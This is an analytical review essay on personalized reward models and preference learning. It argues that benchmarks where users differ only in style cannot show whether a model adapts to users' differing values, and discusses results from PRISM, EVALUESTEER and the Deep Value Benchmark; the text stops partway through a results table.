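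The team started with four influential works on training models from human feedback and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two members read each remaining paper and answered a set of questions about it, such as whether it treats values as revealed preferences or prescribed principles, and whether it treats them as measurable.

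The 82% figure is the more reliable of the two headline results. Annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined value at all. Much of that 75% agreement could be chance, since two people who each answered "no" for a random 79% of papers would agree on about 67% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.22 on this question. Apparently even specialists find it hard to tell whether a paper has explained what it means by values, so the true share of papers that don't could be noticeably higher or lower than 79%.

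The sample is also biased towards the conclusion, because all four starting papers deal with learning from human preferences and papers that cite them are likely to do the same. Hegemann and colleagues caution that the finding describes only the papers in the sample, and they point to exceptions such as ETHICS, a test with explicit moral criteria. The 2024 cut-off also excludes most of the recent work on values.

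With those limits, the review helps explain how style came to be treated as a matter of values. If a preference counts as a value, a person who likes short answers and a person who likes long ones have different values, and a dataset containing both is diverse in values. Smart and colleagues cite a paper in their sample whose target preferences include being concise, humorous, formal, philosophical and sycophantic. Their sample also includes Poddar and colleagues' paper. Smart and colleagues quote with approval its remark that a small set of AI researchers curates the values in current training, and elsewhere list it among the papers that rely on simulated humans.

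### How far the critique holds

The complaint that users differ only in style is literally true of three datasets in the table: Personalized Soups, the thirteen-feature users and, if the knowledge a response assumes counts as style, ELIX. It is nearly true of the Multifaceted Collection. It is wrong about PrefEval, Roleplay and Pets, where users want different content, and it does not quite fit the UltraFeedback variants, where users apply different standards of quality.

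A weaker complaint applies to all of the first twelve rows of the table, where no user is known to have a moral, political or religious commitment that conflicts with another user's. For PersonalLLM, LaMP and the Arena voters, this is partly because nobody has looked for such differences, which may exist in the data. For the rest, it follows from the design. The twelve are well-known or instructive cases rather than a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the proportion for the whole field.

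The four exceptions show that designers can include deeper disagreements, but each has a limitation. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA have no written answers, and PERSONA has no real people. Re3Culture compares answers across cultures, which leaves out disagreements within a culture, such as two sisters from the same town disagreeing about whether their mother should go into a care home.

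## What a score on a style benchmark can and cannot show

A reward model that has learned only from style pairs may predict almost every choice made by users who differ in style. A short proof shows that this gives no reason to expect the model to work for users who differ in values, unless style and values are correlated in the population.

### Why style pairs leave values unknown

Give every answer a style score *s*, such as how brief it is, and a value score *v*, such as how far it favours duty to family. Write Δ*s* and Δ*v* for the first answer's scores minus the second's. A user with style weight *w<sub>s</sub>* and value weight *w<sub>v</sub>* then has this difference in reward:

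$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = w_s\,\Delta s + w_v\,\Delta v$$

A style pair has Δ*v* = 0, so the second term is zero whatever the user's value weight. Let *z<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the user chose the first answer in pair *i* and −1 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the user's choices over many style pairs is

$$L(w_s, w_v) = \prod_i \sigma\big(z_i\,(w_s\,\Delta s_i + w_v \cdot 0)\big) = \prod_i \sigma\big(z_i\, w_s\,\Delta s_i\big)$$

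The value weight has dropped out. Every possible *w<sub>v</sub>* fits the labels equally well, and collecting more style pairs doesn't help.

Suppose two sisters both have *w<sub>s</sub>* = 1, but the elder has *w<sub>v</sub>* = +2 and the younger has *w<sub>v</sub>* = −2. When two answers agree on values and one is a unit briefer, each sister picks the briefer one with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Even after a million such pairs, their records will differ only by chance. If they then see two care-home answers of equal length, the first favouring duty (Δ*s* = 0, Δ*v* = 1), the elder prefers the first with probability 0.88 and the younger with probability 0.12. A model that cannot tell the sisters apart has to make the same prediction for both. If it predicts the duty answer, it is right 88% of the time for the elder and 12% for the younger, an average of 50%, and predicting the autonomy answer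 does no better. Yet the same model may have reached the best possible score on style pairs, which is 73% because each sister picks the briefer answer only 73% of the time.

*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proves that unlimited comparisons determine a person's weights if and only if the differences between the compared items span the whole space of features. Style pairs span only the style part, so they cannot determine all the weights. The same limit applies to training a language model directly on comparisons, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) analyzes only the directions that comparisons can identify.

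There are some ways around the proof, but they help only a little. A developer might know from other data that style and values are correlated. Suppose half of all users favour duty and half favour autonomy, and that 60% of the first group like formal answers, compared with 40% of the second. If the developer guesses "duty" for everyone who likes formality and "autonomy" for everyone else, the guesses will be right on 58% of value pairs like the sisters'. That is better than 50%, but it relies on stereotyping, and for the 40% of users it misjudges, it is right only 12% of the time. The developer also needs data on some people's values to discover the correlation.

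Real pairs also seldom have a Δ*v* of exactly zero, so a large enough dataset might contain some information about people's values. Using it takes many pairs when Δ*v* is small, because the information that a pair gives about *w<sub>v</sub>* shrinks roughly with the square of Δ*v*. Even if style is equal in every pair, estimating the elder sister's value weight with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 40 pairs with Δ*v* = 1 and about 1,600 pairs with Δ*v* = 0.1.

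Pairs of responses that differ in values don't help if the labeller considers only style, as GPT-4 did for Personalized Soups. A model can learn from such labels only that *w<sub>v</sub>*, the weight a user gives to values, is zero. That is correct for the invented users, but most real users do care about values.

Some systems, such as LoRe, learn shared features and fit only the weights for a new user. If none of those features separates a duty answer from an autonomy answer, the system cannot learn which one the user prefers, even from a hundred labelled value pairs. An experiment by Barreto and colleagues, whose system works in the same way, suggests that this is a practical concern. They took a reward model trained without distinguishing between raters and refitted only its last layer to each new user. It did no better than the same model without refitting, whereas features learned with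 raters distinguished gave about 70% accuracy from ten examples. The features that mattered to these simulated users were mostly matters of style, so extending the result to values is an inference. It seems a safe one, because a system is unlikely to learn a feature that never divided its training users.

This still matters because researchers continue to rely on datasets without known moral disagreements. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026), a paper on personalized reward models, tests its method on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM, which it describes as widely used.

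### How many answers it takes to know a user

Critics can also point out that some of these users leave little to learn. Personalized Soups has eight style types, and three noise-free yes-or-no answers can tell them apart because each answer halves the possibilities. A full ranking of Schwartz's ten values has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Twenty-one binary answers can distinguish at most 2,097,152 of them, so at least 22 are necessary. If a person gives the answer that fits their type or ranking only 88% of the time, each answer carries a little under half a bit, and the minimum rises to roughly 7 answers for the style types and 47 for the ranking.

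The comparison overstates the problem, because an assistant rarely needs a full ranking and real values are correlated. If people followed Schwartz's circle exactly, with importance falling on both sides of their top value, knowing the top value would nearly determine the rest of the ranking. Four answers are enough to pick one value out of ten. People don't follow the circle exactly, so the realistic number of answers is probably between 4 and 22.

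Style can also have many dimensions. The thirteen features that Barreto and colleagues used need thirteen answers, more than the simplest version of the circle, and they were hard to infer. When Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both much weaker than current models, were given ten labelled examples from a user, they predicted that user's other choices about as well as chance. The counting argument is therefore fair for benchmarks with two or eight users but weak for style in general. The identifiability argument is stronger because it holds for any number of style features.

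A theorem about a related model suggests how much data each person must supply. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) assumes that people prefer whatever is closest to their personal ideal and that they all measure closeness the same way. If items vary in *d* dimensions and no user makes more than *d* comparisons, it is generally impossible to learn anything about that shared measure from the data, even with infinitely many users. With ten independent values, each person would have to make more than ten comparisons.

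This is compatible with the error bound from Barreto and colleagues, which is lowest when a fixed budget is spent on as many raters as possible, with one example from each. Their bound concerns how closely a model's training error matches its error on the whole population. The system still needs examples from an individual to fit that person's weights.

### Disagreement and the gains from personalization

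Style benchmarks might still show which methods cope with disagreement, even if they cannot measure adaptation to values. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. The first was a version of Personalized Soups with six users, and the second was PersonalLLM, with eight reward models as the users. The third was TL;DR, in which people choose between two summaries of a Reddit post, and the team used the five annotators who had labelled the most pairs.

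They first measured how much the users disagree. A pair counts as contested if any user differs from the others, and as highly contested if at least 30% of users depart from the majority. The table shows these rates next to the accuracy of three methods at the largest training size. The shared model does not use the user's identity, the separate models are each trained on one user, and the personalized model learns a representation of each user but shares everything else across users.

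| Dataset | Contested pairs | Highly contested pairs | Shared model | Separate models | Personalized model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalized Soups | 100% | 98% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

The labels in Personalized Soups are more divided than random labels would be. Six people flipping coins would still agree unanimously on about 3% of pairs, and only 78% of their pairs would be highly contested. A shared model can learn nothing useful from such labels, so its accuracy of 49% is expected.

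Dong and colleagues introduce "room for personalization" to explain the pattern of gains. This is the gap between how well a shared model predicts people's choices and how consistently each person chooses. A person's consistency limits how well any model can predict their choices. The simulated users are perfectly consistent. The team had no repeated labels to measure the TL;DR annotators' consistency, but they argue that human consistency probably does not exceed 90%.

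The personalized model beats the shared one by 37 points on Personalized Soups, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR, and the team reports that these gains track the room available. This is broadly right, but the definition of room, taken literally, gives PersonalLLM 26 points (100 − 74) and TL;DR up to 26 (90 − 64), although their gains differ by ten points. The mismatch arises because the shared TL;DR model falls well short of what a shared model could achieve. A majority vote matches each annotator 81% to 87% of the time, though this is slightly inflated because the majority includes the annotator's own vote. A perfect shared model would therefore leave only 3 to 9 points for personalization, and most of the shortfall comes from failing to learn what the annotators agree about. Three datasets are also too few to establish a relationship, though it would be surprising if personalization helped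 most where people agreed.

None of these quantities depends on what the users disagree about. Personalized Soups has close to the maximum room for personalization, yet none of its users holds a moral view. Replacing "friendly" and "unfriendly" with "duty" and "autonomy" while keeping every label would give the same disagreement rates. Dong and colleagues motivate their work by saying that human values conflict, but their evidence is about conflict in general, and their examples come from style and summary quality.

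Their results do differ between methods. On Personalized Soups, putting a user's ID in front of the prompt gave 50%. Retrieving the user's three most relevant past choices for a 7-billion-parameter model to read gave 48%. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced along with UF-P-2, reached 62%. On TL;DR, by contrast, every trained method scored between 59% and 68%. Rankings also changed between datasets, so a developer might well choose a different method depending on which dataset's results they used. Group Preference Optimization, which learns from many users how to adapt to a new one, was at chance on Personalized Soups but reached 83% for a new PersonalLLM user after only 30 pairs.

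A high average can hide poor results for a user whose preferences differ from the majority's. One of PersonalLLM's eight users, a reward model standing in for a person, agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, while a separate model reached 71%. The personalized model had the best average accuracy, 88%, but reached only 57% for this user. The same average could hide equally poor predictions for a religious minority.

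Training on these labels, which concern expertise, length and friendliness, also made the models worse at recognizing harmful answers, an ability that most people would count as a matter of values. The original reward model picked the safer answer in 92% of the safety comparisons in RewardBench, a general test of reward models. After training on Personalized Soups, this fell to 82% for separate models and to 70% for the shared one. Dong and colleagues call such losses a "personalization tax", though in this case the model without personalization lost more. Contradictory labels probably caused much of the decline.

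### Choosing an answer and writing one

The accuracies above measure whether a model picks the answer that a user preferred. A model that does this well may not be good at writing answers, which is what an assistant has to do. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested this with reward-guided decoding, which steers a language model without retraining it. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), adds a multiple of the reward to each token's log-probability, and chooses the token with the highest total. The team then measured how often this combined score still ranked the user's preferred answer above the rejected one, which they call policy accuracy.

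On TL;DR, the ordering of methods by reward-model accuracy was only weakly related to their ordering by policy accuracy. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. If there are no ties, this means that the two measures put between 54% and about two-thirds of all pairs of methods in the same order. One method with a small separate network for each user had a reward-model accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of 50% to 55%, below the 62% to 65% of the language model with no reward. LoRe, which gives each user a mix of shared rewards, had a reward-model accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. On PRISM, which contains feedback from real people, tau was 0.17 to 0.29.

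To examine what the systems wrote, Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark from researchers' abstracts and titles. A shared reward model ranked the real title above the title of a similar paper 85% of the time, and LoRe did so 66% of the time. When each guided the same 3-billion-parameter model, both sets of generated titles scored 45.1 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the real titles. Titles generated without guidance scored 44.9. Yet the shared reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones in 99.9% of cases. Putting relevant examples of the researcher's past choices in the prompt raised the ROUGE-1 score to 46.8, higher than guidance from any reward model.

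Writing titles is mostly a matter of style, so these results limit what a style score shows even about style. But they may not apply to every way of using a reward model. Guided decoding scores the text after each token, although the model learned from whole answers. Barreto and colleagues avoided this problem by generating up to 40 complete answers and returning the one with the highest score. Simulated users preferred the personalized model's choice more often than the shared model's, and the advantage grew with the number of answers. Rezk and colleagues consider that approach too slow for deployment. Together, the results suggest that an accurate reward model can improve an assistant, but someone has to check the assistant's answers to find out whether it does.

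### Scores on PRISM

If style benchmarks are too easy, personalized reward models should do worse on people who talk about values. PRISM is the usual test of this, since many of its conversations are about values or controversial subjects. The models do score much lower on PRISM than on style benchmarks, but the reasons are hard to separate.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They selected users with at least five preference pairs, had a language model pick out prompts with potential for personalization, and kept only pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. The PRISM part has 723 users. Their method generates possible reasons for each of a user's choices, keeps those that help predict other choices, and turns them into a written persona.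 Adding these personas to a reward model gave no clear improvement on PRISM. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 64.3% without them and 63.1% with them.

Later work has done somewhat better. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer a persona for the situation, write a weighted list of criteria, and score both answers against it. The model reached 65.3% on the same benchmark, compared with 63.3% for their shared model. Averaging 16 such evaluations with 8 based on similar users raised this to 68.1%.

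| Source and data | Shared model | Personalized models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues, Personalized Soups | 49% | 86% (best method) |
| Ryan and colleagues, filtered PRISM | 64.3% | 63.1% (with personas) |
| Zhang and colleagues, filtered PRISM | 63.3% | 65.3%, or 68.1% with repeated scoring |
| Rezk and colleagues, PRISM | 64.5% | 49.1% to 62.7% (seven methods) |

Rezk and colleagues found that all seven personalized methods did worse than the shared model on people not seen in training. They also warn that not every published "PRISM" result comes from PRISM users. The PReF method needs many people to label the same pair, which PRISM doesn't provide. Its developers disclose that they used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the users instead, with 50 simulated users for each pair. LoRe's published code does not reproduce its reported PRISM results.

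Much of the drop from 86% to about 65% may come from real people contradicting themselves, which simulated users don't do, rather than from the move from style to values. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 returning PRISM participants talk to four models, then both rate and rank the conversations. A participant's highest-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. The average Kendall's tau between a participant's ratings and ranking was 0.57, which means that about 79% of pairs were in the same order in both, if ties are ignored. If the users in Personalized Soups contradicted themselves that often, a method that scores 86% would score about 71% with no change in training, so this noise alone could account for most of the drop. The estimate is rough, since rating and ranking are different tasks, and Ryan and colleagues had removed PRISM pairs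 with nearly equal ratings.

There is also far less data about each PRISM user. The median user in the filtered benchmark has 22 pairs from five conversations, and several pairs can come from one turn, because four answers to the same message make six pairs. *EXACT* (2026) reports a similar average of 19.5 pairs, and a separate reward model for each user scored only 50% to 59% there, depending on the base model. By contrast, the 40 most active annotators in TL;DR contributed about 3,750 pairs each, according to *One Adapts to Any* (2026). Scores are also lower with little data when users differ only in style. The method that eventually reached 86% on Personalized Soups scored 55% with only 1,000 training pairs. Twenty-odd pairs are also fewer than the 40 needed in the sisters' example, even though every pair in that example differed sharply in values.

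Scores also depend on the filtering, which selects pairs that are hard for LLM judges, and on how much users agree. PRISM users share enough preferences for a shared model to score well above 60%, which leaves less to gain from telling them apart. In Kirk and colleagues' blind test, participants' favourite first response came from a model tuned to their own past ratings in 31.8% of trials, and from a model tuned on everyone's ratings in 28.5%. Individual tuning added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

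Two studies bear more directly on values. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 predict PRISM users' choices from different facts about them. Its accuracy was 62.4% with no information about the user, 63.2% with the user's own description of what they value, 63.3% with demographic details, and 64.2% with the user's statement of how an AI should behave. These differences are small and reported without error margins, but knowing people's values evidently did little to help o3 predict their choices. Either the choices depended mostly on other things, or o3 could not work out what the values implied. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants preferred the tuned models about as strongly in conversations about values or controversy as in conversations about anything they liked, which gives no sign that values were the main obstacle.

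A correct prediction on PRISM might have nothing to do with values. Ryan and colleagues point out that we can't tell from a choice between two answers whether the user chose based on content or presentation. When they sorted the personas their method wrote for Chatbot Arena users, 93 fell under analytical depth and 82 under structured information, but only 8 under social and environmental concerns. PRISM has fewer everyday requests than Chatbot Arena, so its balance may be different. Still, a reward model could gain several points on PRISM by learning which users like structured answers.

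On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best frontier model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% in every domain, and SynthesizeMe scored between 58% and 62%. The paper reports nearly perfect accuracy for an oracle, so inconsistent labels probably don't explain the low scores. Even so, a low score does not show which kind of preference a model missed.

### What success on style does establish

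A high score on Personalized Soups is still an achievement. Its users give opposite labels to the same pair of responses, so a method can succeed only if it infers each user's preferences from their earlier choices and keeps them separate from other users' preferences. Users with opposed values pose the same problem. If an elder sister picks the answer that favors duty and her younger sister rejects it, no single way of scoring the answers can fit both.

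The best defence of style benchmarks is that a learning algorithm works with lists of numbers, and the mathematics is the same whether a number stands for friendliness or for duty to family. If the training pairs vary in duty, and the model's representation of an answer reflects that variation, then a method that can learn one user's taste for friendliness should be able to learn another's sense of duty. This argument supports reusing the method on new data, but it is no reason to trust a model that has already learned from style pairs, because that model has no information about the sisters' value weights.

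Even for the method, the defence holds only if Δ*v* is as easy to compute as Δ*s*, which is doubtful. A model can measure an answer's length the same way for any question. But duty to family might mean taking in a parent, turning down a job abroad, or lending money to a brother who won't repay it, and the model has to recognize it in all three. A method could estimate weights very well and still fail because it cannot tell which answer a given value favours.

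Failure on a style benchmark is often easier to interpret than success. If a method that learns about users from their choices cannot separate people who want friendly answers from people who want unfriendly ones, even with thousands of clean labels, it is unlikely to separate the sisters. Learning conflicting labels is in that sense necessary but not sufficient for serving different values. This requirement applies only to methods that learn from choices. An assistant that reads a user's written value profile could give the two sisters different advice without learning from any preference pairs.

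## Experiments that set a user's style against the user's values

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find the relevant values in a user's written profile and act on them when the user's style preferences favor a different answer. Each simulated user has a record of moral and political views and a preferred writing style. In some comparisons, the answer in the preferred style supports a position the user rejects. The Deep Value Benchmark (Ashkinaze and colleagues) creates a similar conflict without a profile, so the model has to infer the user's values from past choices.

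In both experiments, models mostly followed the surface feature. This is direct evidence for the critics' worry, but both results have partial explanations that have little to do with how much weight a model gives to values.

### Real respondents, synthetic answers

Ghate and colleagues based the value profiles in their experiment on real people's survey answers. They used ten questions to place about 94,000 World Values Survey respondents on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The largest group, 41%, combined traditional with survival values, and the smallest, 13%, combined traditional with self-expression values. They then identified 18 combinations of views, such as religious and materialist, and picked the respondent with the most varied answers from each. They rewrote that person's survey answers as roughly 200 short statements to create a value profile. One profile includes "God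 is not important in my life" alongside statements about immigrants, neighbours, trust in the police and whether officials count votes fairly.

Each style profile takes one option from each of four families: long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold. Pairing the 16 possible style profiles with the 18 value profiles gives 288 users.

The team matched 24 survey questions to opening messages from PRISM. For example, the question about God's importance goes with "Should I believe in God?" GPT-4o wrote two answers to each message. The two leaned towards opposite responses to the survey question, and neither mentioned the survey. Further prompts turned each answer into eight versions, one for each end of each style family, making 384 in total.

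Each message therefore has four answers in each style family, one for every combination of two stances and two styles. Like the four care-home answers, they make six pairs. With 24 messages and 4 style families, there are 576 different pairs, and judging each on behalf of 288 users gives 165,888 comparisons, though these cover only 24 messages.

The team kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given only the relevant value and style statements. Three annotators from the team's own institutions rated 200 answers and found nearly all of them acceptable. They agreed 98.8% of the time on whether an answer had the intended style but only 84.4% of the time on whether it expressed the intended value, so the values were apparently harder to recognize, even for people who knew what to look for.

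### What a perfect but one-sided judge would score

Six models judged the pairs. Four were LLM judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash with its thinking mode off, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), and two were trained reward models from the Skywork series, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The judges saw no profile, the user's values alone, the style preferences alone, or both. When they saw both, the prompt put values first, put style first, or set no priority. The LLM judges also repeated each profile condition using step-by-step reasoning, for eleven settings in all.

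If two answers differ in stance, the one closer to the user's values counts as correct, even if it has the wrong style. If they share a stance, the one in the preferred style is correct. This rule limits what a judge can score with only part of the information:

| Type of pair | Pairs out of six | Knows only style | Knows only values | Knows both, lets style win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different stance, same style | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
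| Same stance, different style | 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| One answer fits both values and style | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Values and style conflict | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Overall | 6 | 67% | 83% | 83% |

No model reached 75% accuracy when given the full profile. GPT-4.1-Mini came close at about 73% when it reasoned step by step under an instruction to put values first, and scored about 66% without the reasoning. When the prompt contained only the relevant value and style statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. Filtering partly guarantees this figure, because the team had discarded conversations on which GPT-4.1 failed when given exactly those statements. Still, the result means the answers contain the necessary clues, so most of the 25-point gap must come from the difficulty of finding and using the right statement in a long profile.

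When the judges saw only style preferences, GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini and both Skywork models scored about 60%, not far below the maximum possible score of 67% shown in the table. When they saw only values, the maximum was 83%, but GPT-4.1-Mini scored 67% even with reasoning, and the Skywork model built on Qwen scored 52%. These models used most of what they could learn from four sentences about style, but a much smaller share of what they could learn from 200 sentences about values.

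### When the user's style and values conflict

The conflict pairs address the critics' complaint most directly. When given both the user's style and values but not told which to prioritise, all six models leaned towards the answer in the user's preferred style, by an average of 32.8 percentage points. If every choice went to one answer or the other, that is about 66% for style and 34% for values. The Skywork model built on Qwen leaned furthest, by 46.6 points, or about 73% to 27%.

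In the care-home question, suppose a daughter believes strongly in family duty and likes short answers. She could get a long answer about taking her mother in or a short one about choosing a home. At the average rate, a judge would pick the short one for her about two times in three. This breaks no instruction, because the prompt doesn't say whether style or values matter more. But picking the short answer is a worse mistake than picking the long one, because an assistant can easily shorten an answer if she complains, while one that goes against her convictions may mislead her.

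A judge could lean toward style for at least two reasons. It might detect both the user's style and the user's values but give style more weight, or it might detect the style but fail to identify which answer fits the values, so style decides. The second reason mostly explains the lean of the Skywork model built on Qwen. Its 52% with values alone works out to about 53% on the four pairs in which values decide, barely better than guessing. GPT-4.1-Mini, when it reasoned, got about 75% of those pairs right, so its lean may owe more to the weight it gives style.

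The models may lean towards style partly because of the length of the profiles, which contain four statements about style but 200 about values, of which perhaps only one is relevant. Ghate and colleagues tested this by giving the models four statements of each kind, with at least one value statement relevant to the question. The models again leaned significantly towards style. Length is therefore not the whole explanation, but the comparison is still uneven in two respects.

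One difference is that the statements about style match the answers more directly than the statements about values do. A user who likes length "prefers detailed, comprehensive explanations", and the instructions for writing the long answers asked for detailed, expanded and comprehensive text. To use the statement about God, however, a judge must connect it to an answer that mentions friendship, hobbies and humanism as sources of meaning.

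The contrast in style was also larger than the contrast in values. The rewriting prompts asked for maximum contrast in style, and the long answers averaged 218 words, compared with 49 for the short ones. The prompt for values asked GPT-4o only to include the user's stance in an ordinary answer, as a brief example if necessary. In the sample about belief in God, the answer meant for the nonbeliever says that faith is central for some people and unimportant to others, while the answer meant for the believer says that faith can provide purpose and strength but doesn't recommend it, and adds that the choice is personal. The team acknowledges that the "misaligned" answer is sometimes only more neutral than the user's view, not opposed to it, as on abortion.

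Under the earlier formula for reward, *w<sub>s</sub>*Δ*s* + *w<sub>v</sub>*Δ*v*, a judge can favor the preferred style even when it gives style and values equal weight. Suppose *w<sub>s</sub>* = *w<sub>v</sub>* = 1, and the answers differ by two units in style and by one unit in the opposite direction in values. The reward gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so the judge picks the answer in the preferred style σ(1) = 73% of the time. This matches the largest lean in the experiment, even though the judge has no bias. Nobody has measured the two contrasts on a common scale, so their true ratio is unknown, but a factor of two seems quite possible when one answer is more than four times as long as the other.

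The experiment therefore supports the practical claim that these 2025 models, when given a profile with information about both style and values, often follow an obvious difference in style over a subtle difference in values. It is weaker evidence for a psychological claim, because we don't yet know whether they would do the same if the difference in values were just as obvious.

### The older finding that judges reward style

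Ghate and colleagues connect their result to earlier work on "style over substance" in LLM judges. According to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the researchers who introduced MT-Bench in 2023 found that strong LLM judges agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another. They also found that the judges favoured long answers and were swayed by the order of the answers. Other researchers documented the preference for length in more detail in 2024.

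Some of this is now out of date. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that order effects have almost disappeared from the LLM judges of 2026, but that all five judges it tested still had a verbosity-related bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases and found that even strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a newer Skywork reward model, remained highly susceptible to several.

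Without a profile, the models in Ghate and colleagues' experiment tended to prefer long, cold answers that were hard to read, though Gemini preferred short ones. These default preferences can't explain the 32.8-point lean, because half of the simulated users want long answers and half want short ones. A judge that always picked the longer answer would match the user's style in half of the conflict pairs about length and the user's values in the other half, for a lean of zero. Favouring long answers for everyone is a different fault from putting a user's style above that user's values, so fixing it would not necessarily reduce the lean.

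The older bias, a preference for long answers, matters more for benchmark design. If researchers use an LLM judge to label value pairs and don't control for length, some labels will reflect that preference rather than the values the simulated users are supposed to have.

### Secular answers by default

Because the experiment varies values and style separately, it also shows which values the models favour when they have no user profile. All six tended to choose answers in which God matters little, national pride is low, respect for authority is not a priority, and quality of life comes before economic and physical security. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether to trust other people. Their choices fall in the secular, self-expression quarter of the Inglehart–Welzel map. When given a profile, they were also one or two points more accurate for secular users than for other users.

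The scores also reflect this lean. The Skywork model built on Qwen got only 45% right without a profile, which is worse than guessing. Without a profile, a model gives every user the same answer, so on style pairs it is right for exactly half of the users. To reach 45% overall, it must have been right on only about 43% of the pairs in which values decide. Its default choices therefore conflicted with the views of the 18 respondents more often than they matched. This could also add a little to the apparent preference for style over values. If a judge picks a secular answer for a religious user by default, and that answer happens to be in the user's preferred style, the choice counts as following style.

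The evidence for a secular lean is reasonably good, but the wording of the answers may exaggerate it. In the sample about God, the secular answer is also more balanced. It covers both believers and people who find meaning elsewhere, while the religious answer focuses on the benefits of faith. A judge that picked the more balanced answer would look secular on this question. Balance is less likely to explain the models' choices about national pride or authority, unless the secular answers to those questions are also more balanced.

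Other work suggests that such leanings have several sources. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open-weight reward models using word lists from psychology. Reward models built on Llama preferred words associated with agency, roughly the pursuit of one's own goals, while those built on Gemma preferred words associated with communion, roughly closeness to others. Christian and colleagues also trained reward models on preference data from different sources and in different amounts, and found the difference surprisingly durable. A reward model trained on varied human preferences may therefore still reflect the values of the language model it was built on.

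*Reward Model Perspectives* found that reward models poorly match the views of several demographic groups on controversial topics. Prompts that steered the models towards a target group were not enough to fix this. The paper studied groups and Ghate and colleagues simulate individuals, but both results suggest that adding information about people to a prompt only partly corrects a model's defaults.

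### Past choices with two explanations

In the Deep Value Benchmark, Ashkinaze and colleagues show the model a series of a user's choices, without describing the user. In these choices, a value and a shallow feature always appear together. The researchers then separate the two and ask the model what the user would choose next.

Six of the benchmark's eleven values are duties adapted from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as fidelity, justice and not harming others, and the other five come from Schwartz. The 20 shallow features concern how an AI agent behaves, and include formal or informal address and frequent or minimal feedback. Some of these features are closer to tastes than to style, so the experiment compares values with more than style.

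In one trial, a user chooses between AI agents for legal work. The model first reads four of the user's past choices. In each, the user picked an agent that avoids causing harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and sends updates only when necessary. For example, one preferred agent plans tasks to avoid pitfalls and regularly reports progress, while the rejected agent reviews old decisions for inaccuracies and reports only as needed.

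The test question swaps which option sends frequent updates. The user now needs an agent to draft and review communications with colleagues. Option A avoids harming the legal team or its cases but interrupts only when absolutely necessary. Option B looks for potential communication errors, resolves them, and sends frequent, detailed updates. The model must say which option the user would more likely choose. Choosing A counts as following the value, and choosing B counts as following the shallow feature.

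The team built 400 such combinations across eight areas, including health care, finance and education. They wrote ten test questions for each combination and asked each question three times, after a handful of past choices, after 20 and after 40. In total, they put 12,000 questions to each of nine models and got usable answers to 97% of them.

Three studies with human participants checked the materials. In the rating study described earlier, the average ratings of values and shallow preferences differed by about one standard deviation, a large difference that still leaves much overlap. In another study, people who knew which value a user preferred predicted the intended choice in 91% of 200 trials. In the third, people matched the written options to the intended combinations of value and feature in 98% of 210 trials.

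These studies show that people recognize the distinction between style and values and can see it in the texts. But Ashkinaze and colleagues did not ask people to do the main task, which is to predict a user's next choice from past choices that either style or values could explain. Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to judge how low a model's score is.

### Thirty per cent for the value

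On average, the models followed the user's values over the user's style in 30% of cases, and none reached 50%. The table shows each model's share under the ordinary prompt, when the model wrote a short rationale before answering, and when it was explicitly told to follow the user's underlying values. The last two columns come from a sample of 1,302 questions.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With a rationale | Told to follow values |
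| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |

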